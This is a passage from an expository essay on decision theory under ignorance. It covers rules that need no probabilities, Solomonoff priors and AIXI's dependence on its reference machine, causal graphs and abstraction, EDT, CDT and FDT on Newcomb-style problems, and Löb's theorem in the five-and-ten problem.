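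This seems the most sensible answer, but the method's conclusions can change abruptly. It also gives 0.5 if the upper limit is 0.999, but a limit of 1, which provides no information, allows any probability from 0 to 1. Jaeger replies that any limit below 1, however weak, introduces "life" as a concept that matters. One could extend this to say that a ticket introduces the concepts it pays on. "Colorful" would then have a probability of 1/2, and the agent would refuse the ticket. But if the seller also offered a ticket on "red", there would be three cells (red, another color, colorless), "colorful" would have a probability of 2/3, and the agent would buy the first ticket.

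Some authors think that the dependence doesn't need to be fixed. Paris and Alena Vencovská argued in 1997 that whether someone uses one word or a combination of two is relevant information. Halpern and Koller have some sympathy for this, since a designer's vocabulary reflects expectations about the world, and nobody can learn from evidence without some expectations. But they also imagine two agents that have not yet observed anything and have different sensors, and so different vocabularies. Both can talk about the distance to a tree. If vocabulary is evidence, they should disagree about that distance, and each should change its mind if they swap sensors, which is hard to accept.

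The problem concerns agents who start without evidence. Someone who already has definite beliefs about where an object is can express them in Cartesian or polar coordinates and adjust the probabilities to fit.

### Choosing without probabilities

Another response to ignorance is to use a decision rule that needs no probabilities. Milnor proposed that such a rule should satisfy column duplication, under which listing a state twice does not change the choice. Maskin considers this the condition that best captures complete ignorance. An agent who gave two halves of a state more weight than the whole would be claiming to know something about how likely they are.

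The Laplace rule violates the condition, as the example of o1 and o2 showed. Suppose one option pays 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, and another pays 4 in both. The options average 5 and 4, so the rule picks (10, 0). If the second state is listed twice, the options become (10, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 4), with averages of 3⅓ and 4, so the rule picks the other option. The other rules in the table satisfy the condition.

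| Rule | Picks the option with | Choice with two columns | Choice with three columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | The highest average | (10, 0) | (4, 4, 4) |
| Maximin | The best worst payoff | (4, 4) | (4, 4, 4) |
| Maximax | The best top payoff | (10, 0) | (10, 0, 0) |
| Hurwicz, with weight 0.5 on the best payoff | The highest weighted average of best and worst | (10, 0) | (10, 0, 0) |
| Minimax regret | The smallest possible shortfall from the best option in any state | (10, 0) | (10, 0, 0) |

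*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a short proof of the economist Leonid Hurwicz's result that these rules, if they rank options transitively, can take into account only each option's best and worst payoffs. Suppose an agent doesn't care which state has which payoff. She is then indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Duplicating the second column doesn't change her ranking, so she is also indifferent between (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 10). Since the order doesn't matter, she is indifferent between (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10). Any option (0, k, 10), with k between 0 and 10, is at least as good as the first of these and no better than the second, so she must be indifferent to the value of k.

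But (0, 10, 10) is better than (0, 0, 10) in the second state and equal in the others, so an agent who is indifferent between them violates strong dominance. Gustafsson's impossibility proof uses much the same steps. According to Gustafsson, maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret all violate strong dominance. Leximin satisfies it by comparing the second-worst payoffs when the worst are equal, and so on. It still violates column duplication, since it ranks (2, 1) and (1, 2) equally but prefers (1, 2, 2) to (2, 1, 1).

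The Laplace rule also has the advantage of ignoring bonuses that are the same for every option. Suppose every option's payoff in the second state rises by 10, so that (10, 0) and (4, 4) become (10, 10) and (4, 14). The agent gets this bonus whatever she chooses, so it seems that it shouldn't affect her choice. The Laplace rule still picks the first option, but maximin switches from the second to the first. Maskin reports a theorem by Milnor that only the Laplace rule ignores such bonuses and also satisfies symmetry between states, weak dominance and two conditions on how choices from different sets of options fit together. An agent who accepts the other conditions must therefore choose between ignoring bonuses and ignoring duplicate columns.

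One could remove the conflict by finding the correct list of states. Gustafsson considers counting two states as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. He concedes that this would probably produce an enormous number of states, since for almost any two states, some possible option would have different outcomes in them.

*A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) does without states and describes each action only by the set of its possible consequences, so there are no columns to duplicate. The only rules that satisfy two natural-looking conditions are again those that depend solely on the best and worst consequences. Giving each distinct outcome equal weight violates those conditions, and Gustafsson points out that it also ranks (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) equally, because both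 have the outcomes 1 and 2.

### Priors based on program length

A more ambitious approach uses a language that can express every computable hypothesis. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, from the 1960s, gives a weight of 2⁻ⁿ to each n-bit program that could have produced the agent's observations, so it favors simple explanations. But a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, just as the number of possibilities depends on vocabulary. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other computer if it has a suitable translator.

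The choice of machine matters less for prediction as data accumulate. If a translator takes 100 bits, the shortest program for any string is at most 100 bits longer on the new machine. The number of mistakes that Solomonoff's method makes on a computable sequence of bits is at most proportional to the length of the shortest program for that sequence, so changing machines adds only a constant to the bound. But *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that for a short sequence, one can choose a machine that predicts any given continuation. It recommends putting existing knowledge at the start of the data, which makes the sequence longer and the machine less important. The ticket buyer has no such knowledge, so a suitable machine could give "colorful" almost any probability.

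The dependence on the reference machine can be permanent for an agent that acts. AIXI, a theoretical agent Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses a universal prior over all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that some reference machines make AIXI behave very badly, however much data it collects.

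Their main construction starts with any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. Let ξ be an ordinary universal prior's prediction of what will happen. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. They then combine the two into a new universal prior,

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change their relative weights, which are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Deviating from π brings nothing if ν is right and a value of at most 1 if ξ is right, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore sticks to π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

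With ε = 0.01, the expected punishment for deviating keeps AIXI following any policy π that it expects to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward. If AIXI gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right, AIXI will keep following π and do worse than random guessing. The machine behind this prior need not be exotic by the usual measure, since at ε = 0.01 it can imitate the original machine with a translator of only 7 bits.

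In another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, AIXI has a fixed lifetime, and the machine scrambles AIXI's actions with random bits before they reach the environment. Every policy then has the same expected reward, so what AIXI does depends only on how it breaks ties.

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so it discovers its mistakes, whereas an agent that never deviates from the policy π never learns what other actions would have led to. AIXI does learn to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly. It also succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about the next reward, because later punishment can't deter it.

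The same dependence affects a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same machine as AIXI. If the measure uses a different machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

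Excluding these machines as unnatural would require a definition of a natural machine, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the process doesn't settle on any distribution. Another proposal allows only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

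Changing the agent works better. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an exploring agent whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever reference machine it uses. To do this, it must sometimes take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best performance still possible from its current position, so an agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap where every policy gets almost no reward.

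## Causal graphs, choice of variables and descriptions of the act

An agent who has settled all her probabilities may still have to choose between models that recommend different acts. Let X = 1 mean that someone takes a tonic and Y = 1 that they are healthy. Health is worth 1 and the tonic costs 0.2. X and Y are both 1 with probability 0.45 and both 0 with probability 0.45, and the other two combinations have probability 0.05 each. This distribution fits both the causal graph X → Y, in which the tonic makes people healthy, and the graph Y → X, in which the tonic has no effect on health but healthy people are more likely to take it.

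| | Take the tonic | Don't take it |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, either graph | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.1 |
| CDT, X → Y | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.1 |
| CDT, Y → X | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.5 |

EDT takes the tonic under both graphs, but CDT takes it only under X → Y. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) computes CDT's values with a method from Judea Pearl that is defined only given a causal graph. The graph splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable, which is the variable's probability given its direct causes. To compute an act's effects, one deletes the act's own factor and fixes the act's value in the others. X → Y splits the distribution into P(X) · P(Y | X), and deleting P(X) leaves P(Y | X), so taking the tonic gives a 0.9 chance of health. Y → X splits it into P(Y) · P(X | Y), and deleting P(X | Y) leaves P(Y), so the chance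 of health is 0.5 whatever she does.

### Whether the arrow is part of the encoding

A Bayesian network is a graph that shows how a probability distribution factors, and its arrows need not represent causes. P(X) · P(Y | X) and P(Y) · P(X | Y) are the same joint distribution, so reversing the arrow between X and Y changes only how that distribution is written.

An arrow in a causal graph implies a prediction. If a researcher tossed a coin to decide who takes the tonic, X → Y implies that 90% of the takers and 10% of the others would be healthy, while Y → X implies 50% in both groups. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that EDT's probabilities can come from watching similar agents choose, whereas CDT's require an experiment that assigns choices at random. Two graphs can imply different observable results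 even if causation has no definition in terms of observable phenomena. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some theorists avoid causal principles because nobody has given such a definition.

An observer could also sometimes learn from an agent's choices which way she thinks the arrow points. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) consider an agent who ranks interventions such as "set Y to y", including conditional ones such as "if the interest rate is 5%, borrow $1,000,000". Suppose that in some fully described situation, she is indifferent between setting Y to y and setting Y to y while also setting Z to z. If she cares about Z, this suggests she thinks setting Y to y would produce z anyway. Halpern and Piermont prove that if her preferences satisfy certain axioms, she ranks interventions by expected utility in some causal model, and they characterize when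 that model is unique.

A causal theorist therefore needs a standard of equivalence that preserves the effects of interventions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) supplies one, on which two models with the same variables and allowed interventions are equivalent if they give the same probability to every statement about what would hold if certain variables had certain values. The two tonic graphs are not equivalent by this standard, because "if she took the tonic, she would be healthy" has a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other.

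This standard still ignores some differences. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) notes that the equations behind a causal graph contain more information than the graph and the effects of all interventions combined. For example, suppose an agent chooses X and wins if Y = 1. Y might always match a fair coin toss, or it might match the toss if X = 0 and reverse it if X = 1. Under both equations, Y = 1 has a probability of one half whatever she does, so CDT evaluates her acts identically. But only under the second equation would an agent who lost have won by choosing differently. If she minds that kind of regret, it has to be included in the outcomes.

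### Replacing the prediction with its accuracy

If the arrows are part of a causal model's content, the agent needs a source for them. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, states two assumptions that most methods for inferring arrows from data rely on. The causal Markov assumption is that if the variables have no hidden common causes, each is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. The faithfulness assumption is that there are no independencies beyond those this implies. Together they imply that two independent variables have no arrow between them.

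Suppose an agent has records of many earlier players of Newcomb's problem, listing each player's choice and whether the prediction was right. The predictor was right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, so accuracy is independent of choice, and the method draws no arrow between them. CDT then holds the probability of a correct prediction fixed at 99% for both acts, so it one-boxes, as the simplest expected utility formula did under the accuracy partition. If the records had listed the prediction instead of its accuracy, the method would have found a dependence between choice and prediction. The agent knows that the prediction came first, so she would not draw an arrow from choice to prediction, and CDT would two-box.

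The causal theorist can reply that the inferred graph is false. The agent's choice influences whether the prediction is right, which is why Lewis's dependency hypotheses exclude the accuracy partition. Both of Spirtes's assumptions fail for this pair of variables. A player's disposition is a hidden common cause of the choice and, through the prediction, of the accuracy. The independence is also a coincidence, which would disappear if the predictor were slightly better at spotting one-boxers than two-boxers.

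An experiment would expose the mistake. Suppose 80% of players are disposed to take one box, and an experimenter tosses a coin after the prediction and makes each player choose as the coin dictates. The prediction would then be right for 79.4% of those who had to take one box and 20.6% of those who had to take both. Imaging gave the same figures earlier, and CDT again two-boxes when it uses them.

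This reply seems correct, and it is enough for an agent who knows how the game works. But it does not help a program that receives only the table of frequencies, because nothing in the table shows that "prediction right" is a bad variable to reason with. For such a program, CDT's verdict depends on which variables the record-keeper chose to record.

A modeler can cause the same problem without renaming anything. Everitt and colleagues describe environments with a hidden state, such as whether the opaque box is full, that influences both the agent's actions and its observations. The modeler can merge all the hidden states into one and treat the remaining uncertainty as chance that operates after the action. The probabilities of actions and observations stay the same, so EDT's choice does too. But with a single hidden state, CDT always agrees with EDT when the agent evaluates one action at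 a time. If the box is equally likely to be full or empty, CDT values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000 before the merger, and at $990,000 and $11,000 afterwards. The causal theorist can again object that the merged model is false, because the contents of the box are fixed before the agent chooses. Everitt and colleagues consider it an open question how to divide uncertainty between the hidden state and chance in general.

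### Acting on total cholesterol

Sometimes a variable is unsuitable because it can be changed in more than one way. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, start from the idea that a causal hypothesis should predict how the world will respond to an intervention. Their example is total cholesterol, the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. According to the medical consensus, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. Researchers once put patients on diets that changed total cholesterol, and some found that raising it increased heart disease while others found the opposite.

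Suppose, for illustration, that each extra point of LDL adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk and each extra point of HDL subtracts 0.2. One diet raises LDL by 20 points and another raises HDL by 20. Both raise total cholesterol by 20, but the first adds 4 percentage points to the risk and the second subtracts 4. An agent whose model contains only total cholesterol would treat the two diets as the same act. But "raise total cholesterol by 20" has no definite expected utility until someone specifies how much of the increase is LDL and how much is HDL.

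Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, state when a change of variables avoids such problems. Let τ turn each state of a detailed model into a state of a coarser one, and let ω turn each allowed intervention i on the detailed model into one on the coarser model. The coarser model is an exact transformation if, for every i,

P(τ(x) after i) = P(y after ω(i)).

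Intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same distribution as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the coarser model. Every intervention on the coarser model must also correspond to at least one on the detailed model.

They also require ω to preserve order: if j includes everything in i, ω(j) must include everything in ω(i). Suppose two taps fill a bath, one of them running at exactly 1 liter a minute, and the coarser model contains only the total flow. Closing the other tap sets the total to 1, and closing both sets it to 0. Closing both taps includes closing the one, but "set the total to 0" contradicts "set the total to 1", so ω does not preserve order here.

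An exact transformation leaves CDT's choice unchanged if ω covers all the available acts and the agent's utility depends only on the coarser variables. The expected utility of i is then the average of u(τ(x)) after i, which equals the average of u(y) after ω(i). Renaming variables is always exact. Averaging them is exact in a simple linear system where n inputs affect m outputs and every input has the same total effect a. The average output then rises by na/m for each unit of the average input. LDL and HDL do not meet this condition because their effects have opposite signs.

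The condition also shows what goes wrong in the accuracy version of Newcomb's problem. Choice and accuracy together determine the prediction, so replacing the prediction with its accuracy loses no information. The new model is exact if it keeps the experimental figures of 79.4% and 20.6%. The graph the agent inferred from records uses 99% for both acts, so it is not an exact transformation of the true model. CDT can give the same advice after a change of variables if the agent translates the effects of interventions along with the states, but not if it infers those effects from the new variables' joint distribution.

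### Whether exactness is enough

Beckers and Halpern think that exact transformations equate models that differ in important ways. If two models allow no interventions and each gives one situation a probability of 1, they can be exact transformations of each other even if they describe unrelated things. Requiring the models to match for every probability distribution over the detailed model's background conditions rules out this example.

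In another example, two models of a pair of lamps still pass the exactness test relative to each other, although only one has an arrow between the lamps. In the first model, switching on lamp 1 also switches on lamp 2, and the only allowed interventions set lamp 1. In the second, the lamps are unconnected, and the only allowed interventions set both to the same value. Both models pass because the lamps always end up matching. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) likewise describes a coarser model that passes the test even though it has lost a causal link.

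To exclude such cases, Beckers and Halpern let the translation of states determine the translation of interventions, and require every coarser state to correspond to some detailed one. Their strictest notion, constructive abstraction, divides the detailed variables into clusters and derives each coarser variable from one cluster. For example, a campaign model with 99 voters in three groups might keep only each group's total vote and the winner. This loses nothing if the campaign can only decide which advertisements to run, but changing one person's vote has no obvious counterpart in a model of group totals. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) adopts the stricter approach because exact transformation is "arguably too flexible".

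For a single decision, however, the flexible notion seems to be enough. Beckers and Halpern say the lamps pose no problem if we consider only the allowed interventions. An agent who can only press one button gets the same results from wired lamps as from unconnected ones. She needs the stricter notion if she might later be able to set the lamps separately, or if her objective counts only effects that travel along certain arrows.

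### Smoking, and smoking with a craving

EDT avoids these problems because it ignores the arrows in a causal graph, and because Jeffrey's formula gives an act the same value however one divides the states. But its recommendation can still depend on which propositions represent the acts.

Everitt and colleagues give numbers for a version of the smoking lesion problem in which a parasite replaces the lesion and petting a kitten replaces smoking. Half of all people have the parasite, and 80% of those with it pet the kitten, compared with 20% of the rest. Petting the kitten has a value of 1, and the parasite's effects have a value of −10. Someone who pets the kitten has the parasite with probability 0.8, so petting has an expected value of 1 − 8 = −7, while refraining has an expected value of −2. EDT therefore refrains. CDT leaves the probability of the parasite at 0.5 for both acts, so it pets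 the kitten, for an expected value of −4 rather than −5.

Now suppose that the lesion makes people smoke only by giving them a craving. Of those with the lesion, 90% have the craving, compared with 10% of the rest. Seven in eight people with the craving smoke, as does one in eight without it, whether or not they have the lesion. These figures reproduce the smoking rates above, 80% with the lesion and 20% without it.

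| Proposition for the act | Chance of the lesion | EDT's value |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.8 | −7 |
| Refrain | 0.2 | −2 |
| Notice a craving and smoke | 0.9 | −8 |
| Notice a craving and refrain | 0.9 | −9 |
| Notice no craving and smoke | 0.1 | 0 |
| Notice no craving and refrain | 0.1 | −1 |

Smoking is better than abstaining by 1 whether or not the agent has the craving, but worse by 5 if the agent doesn't distinguish the two cases. Most smokers have the craving and most abstainers don't, so the average of −7 for smoking comes mainly from −8s, and the average of −2 for abstaining comes mainly from −1s. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

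Defenders of EDT argue in the "tickle defense" that a rational agent will notice her craving before she decides. On this view, smoking gives her no further bad news, so EDT recommends smoking on evidential grounds. Once she is certain of the craving, mentioning it in her description of the act also makes no difference, because her probabilities already take it into account. The defense therefore relies on a claim about what rational agents know instead of a choice between descriptions.

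That claim may be too strong. People often don't know their own motives, and a lesion could affect behavior in ways they can't notice. If 95% of cravers with the lesion smoke but only 50% of cravers without it do, smoking is still evidence of the lesion after she has noticed the craving. Smoking then has a value of about −8.4 and refraining about −4.7, so EDT refrains. The defense is also a problem for those who like EDT because it one-boxes. If Newcomb's predictor relied entirely on a feeling that the agent can notice, the same reasoning would make EDT two-box.

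### Conditioning on an action or on a policy

In a problem with several steps, EDT can treat either the next action or the agent's whole future policy as evidence. Everitt and colleagues define both versions and show that they can give different results. Suppose an agent may look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing. The plan "look, then take both" is worth $501,000 if she conditions on one action at a time, because looking is no evidence about the contents. It is worth $11,000 if she conditions on the whole plan, because planning to take both boxes is evidence that the opaque one is empty. Both versions still recommend not looking and then taking one box here.

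They recommend different actions when the agent can visit a doctor before she might meet a kitten. The doctor costs 4 and cures the parasite. If she skips the doctor, she will certainly meet a kitten if she is healthy, but has only a 0.2 probability of meeting one if she is infected. EDT would never pet the kitten, so the question is whether to skip the doctor and leave any kitten alone.

If the agent conditions on one action at a time, skipping the doctor gives her no evidence about whether she has the parasite. She has a 40% chance of falling ill without seeing a kitten and a 60% chance of meeting one, after which leaving it alone reduces the probability of infection to 1/21. Skipping the doctor has an expected utility of 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.29, so she goes. If she instead conditions on her whole policy, the probability of infection at the start falls to 11/31. Skipping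 then has an expected utility of about −3.55, so she doesn't go to the doctor.

The second result depends on an idle move. Every agent in the model acts twice, so an infected agent who meets no kitten still makes a second move. This move has no effect, and the model treats it as a fair coin toss. A complete policy specifies that move too, so conditioning on the policy halves the weight of these histories, from 0.20 to 0.10, compared with 0.01 for infected agents who leave a kitten alone and 0.20 for healthy agents who do. Without the idle move, the probability of infection is 0.21/0.41, or about 51%. Skipping the doctor is then worth −5.12, so she goes to the doctor. Deleting this superfluous move changes her choice, even though the deletion is one of Thompson's harmless transformations of a game tree.

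CDT has only one sequential version, because an intervention on a future action is no evidence about the past. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal agent assigns the same probabilities to her next observation whether she evaluates her next action or her whole policy.

### Options without descriptions

The problem of describing acts arises for both EDT and CDT. Schwarz (2020) argues in *Objects of Choice* that no ordinary proposition quite correctly represents an option in either theory.

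A proposition can contain too much information. Suppose you find a shrub whose berries are either blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries, and you assign probability 0.6 to tutsan. Eating a blueberry has utility 1, eating a tutsan berry has utility −10, and walking away has utility 0. If the option is "eat a berry from this shrub", its expected utility is 0.4 − 6 = −5.6. If the option is "eat a blueberry", which may be a true description of the same act, its expected utility is 1, and according to the theory you should eat.

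A proposition can also specify too little about an act. Schwarz imagines someone who is rewarded for closing her eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them on purpose. She can't choose to close them unintentionally, so she keeps them open. If any closing would most likely be unintentional, "I close my eyes" has a high expected utility, and a theory that counted it as an option would recommend it.

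One could avoid such cases by describing only what is certainly within the agent's control. Even "I raise my arms" fails this test, because it rules out being paralyzed. Someone with a strong wish not to be paralyzed would then have a reason to raise her arms, which is absurd. "I decide to raise my arms" is only a limited improvement. An expert marksman adjusts his aim to the wind by choosing among thousands of slightly different postures. "I decide to shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish them, and he doesn't know the exact joint angles he is choosing. An agent can also be unsure what she has decided.

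Jeffrey suggested treating an option as an assignment of probabilities to several possible acts. For example, a robot might have the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. Schwarz thinks this is nearly right but asks where the numbers come from, since they should change when the robot learns that the floor is slippery.

His own solution gives each internal control state, such as a motor command, a primitive tag in the domain of the agent's probabilities. The tag for a command L does not describe the command or its effects. The robot learns from experience how likely it is to move left given the tag, and choosing the tag triggers the command. Renaming the tags consistently is harmless because they have no content beyond their learned connections.

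This removes the problem of finding the right words for an act, but some of the earlier difficulties remain. If people with the lesion choose the tag for smoking more often, the tag is evidence of the lesion, and applying EDT still requires specifying what else the agent knows. CDT still needs its causal structure, because the tags don't distinguish evidence from influence. Schwarz also sets aside cases in which something interferes with the decision itself, such as a demon who strikes the agent down when she is about to decide to turn left.

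### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott and colleagues propose mechanised causal graphs, which represent more of this structure. In these graphs, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, R. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from R to D and another runs from R to the mechanism behind the prediction, so the graph shows why choice and prediction are correlated.

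The theories now differ in which node they use and whether they condition or intervene on it. Given observations o, EDT computes E[U | D = d, o], so the choice is evidence about R and hence about the prediction. CDT computes E[U | do(D = d), o], which cuts the arrow from R to D, so the choice is not evidence about either. FDT, as MacDermott and colleagues define it, computes E[U | do(R = r)]. It ignores the observations and intervenes on the rule, which changes both the choice and the prediction.

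This notation separates two questions that the names of the theories combine. The first is whether to condition, intervene physically, or intervene "logically" (on every instance of the agent's algorithm). The second is whether to evaluate an action given what the agent has seen or, as an updateless agent does, a rule without regard to what she has seen. The table gives the six combinations. In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills the second if it expects her to take only that box when she sees that it is full. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, she and a player with identical source code each cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

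| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
| FDT that uses observations | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The extra nodes also help to exclude incoherent problems. If a supposedly reliable predictor shows the agent its prediction of her choice, she can adopt the rule "take one box only if the million is absent" and always make the prediction wrong. In an ordinary graph, the choice and the prediction would depend on each other. This cycle disappears if predictions depend instead on the rule (for example, on what she would do if she saw a full box), as MacDermott and colleagues recommend.

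A separate node for the rule could also fix the doctor example. If 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones have the rule "pet any kitten", an agent with the opposite rule has a 0.2 chance of infection. Skipping the doctor is then worth −2, with or without the idle move.

Whoever draws the graph must still decide what it means to intervene on the rule. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it could mean changing the compiled program in one machine, which leaves the twin's program alone, or changing how the source code compiles everywhere, which changes both. Only the second reading gives a graph with an arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's. "Raise total cholesterol" is also ambiguous until someone specifies how, but researchers can remove that ambiguity by testing each diet separately. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody knows of an experiment, even in principle, that would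 measure the effects of a logical intervention.

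## World models written as programs that contain the agent

In a mechanised causal graph, whoever draws the graph decides what depends on the agent's rule. Some LessWrong contributors instead wrote the whole world as a computer program containing the agent, and tried to have the agent work out from the code what its choice affects.

Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) gives the basic set-up. A program called agent() returns a number that stands for an action. Another program, world(), calls agent() at one or more points and returns a utility. Neither program takes input or uses chance, and the agent can read the source code of both. In Newcomb's problem, agent() returns 1 to take only the opaque box or 2 to take both. world() calls agent() once to determine whether the million goes in the opaque box, calls it again to determine which boxes the agent takes,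 and returns the total.

Slepnev's agent looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form

if agent() = a, then world() = u.

The agent then returns the action a with the highest utility u. In Newcomb's problem, it can prove by reading world(), without looking inside agent(), that returning 1 leads to $1,000,000 and returning 2 leads to $1,000, so it returns 1.

The agent returns 1, so "agent() = 2" is as false as "2 + 2 = 5". In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. "If agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000" is therefore true, but so is "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000,000,000". The statement about the billion doesn't mislead the agent, because the agent can't prove it. If it could, it would return 2 to get the billion, but world() would return 1,000, so the proof system would have proved something false.

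### A world with no inputs

This set-up is a problem for the idea that a choice should depend only on a model's input-output behavior. Suppose one program returns 10 if agent() is 1 and 5 otherwise, and another always returns 10. If the agent returns 1, both programs return 10, and since neither takes an input, they are extensionally equal. But the agent's choice affects the output of only the first program. An agent given the second program would prove that both actions, 1 and 2, lead to 10, and would have to break the tie. If it chose 2 and the first program described the real world, it would get 5.

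A commenter on Slepnev's post objected that many programs compute the same function, so a function would capture the agent's preferences better than a program does. Vladimir Nesov's reply was openly intensional. He said that a program without inputs defines a constant, and that what matters is how the program defines it, "and not at all what that constant is".

Restricting the agent to true statements about the world doesn't help. Another commenter imagines a world that returns 1,000 if agent() is 1 and 5 otherwise, and an agent that relies on a faulty source of mathematical intuition. The source assigns 99% probability to the claim that returning 1 yields a utility of 1 and returning 2 yields 5. The agent therefore returns 2 and gets 5 instead of 1,000. Both statements are then true, the first only because the agent didn't return 1. To find out what its choice affects, the agent needs statements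 that follow from the code in the right way.

One could try to turn the world back into a function by replacing each call to agent() with a variable and running the program for each value. Slepnev concedes that proof search adds little to this method when every dependence on the agent is a visible call. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) describes versions of Newcomb's problem in which some of the dependence on the agent is hidden.

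| Program | The predictor fills the box according to | The payout depends on |
|---|---|---|
| world() | agent() | agent() |
| world2() | agent2() | agent() |
| world3(action) | agent2() | the input |

Here agent2() always returns the same number as agent() but may otherwise look nothing like it. In world(), replacing the calls changes both the prediction and the boxes taken, so the substitution method one-boxes. In world2(), it changes only the boxes taken. Taking both then adds $1,000 whatever agent2() returns, so the method two-boxes and gets $1,000. It acts like FDT on one encoding and like CDT on the other. An agent that searches for proofs one-boxes on both if it can prove that agent2() and agent() return the same number. (When a piece of the world counts as the agent's algorithm is a further question.)

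Nesov considers the third program's explicit input misleading because it draws attention to one of the two routes by which the decision affects the payout, when the other is just as important. He recommends substituting agent() for the input, "forgetting about the seams", and working out every dependence from scratch. He calls this kind of influence ambient control, because the agent controls the world through any part whose behavior it can infer from its own decision.

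An agent can depend on code without depending on every detail of it. For example, the proof-searching agent has to read the program, but it treats world() and world2() alike.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that can read its own code may also prove things about its own choice. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain how this can go wrong. In their example, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and its payoff is the value of the bill it takes. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof that taking the $5 leads to some payoff x and taking the $10 leads to some payoff y, with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

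The reason is Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Here □P means "PA proves P". By the theorem, if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. So PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P" only when it can prove P itself.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □P → P, and add "P is false" to its axioms. The enlarged system proves that PA doesn't prove P, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to PA produces a contradiction, PA proves P.

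Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0".

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent eventually finds a proof that the 5 is better, so it takes the 5.
3. The world pays 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true because its "if" part is false.
5. So if PA proves P, P is true. PA can carry out this reasoning from the source code, so it proves □P → P.
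6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, and the agent takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it contains no mistakes and everything it proves is true. More thinking doesn't help the agent, and neither does experience, because the agent never takes the 10 and so never sees the result of taking it.

The example is slightly contrived, since the agent takes the 10 only by default. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that apply the same procedure to every action. (UDT is updateless decision theory.) These agents have an oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether PA proves a given statement. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the action would bring. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, choosing the one listed last if there is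 a tie.

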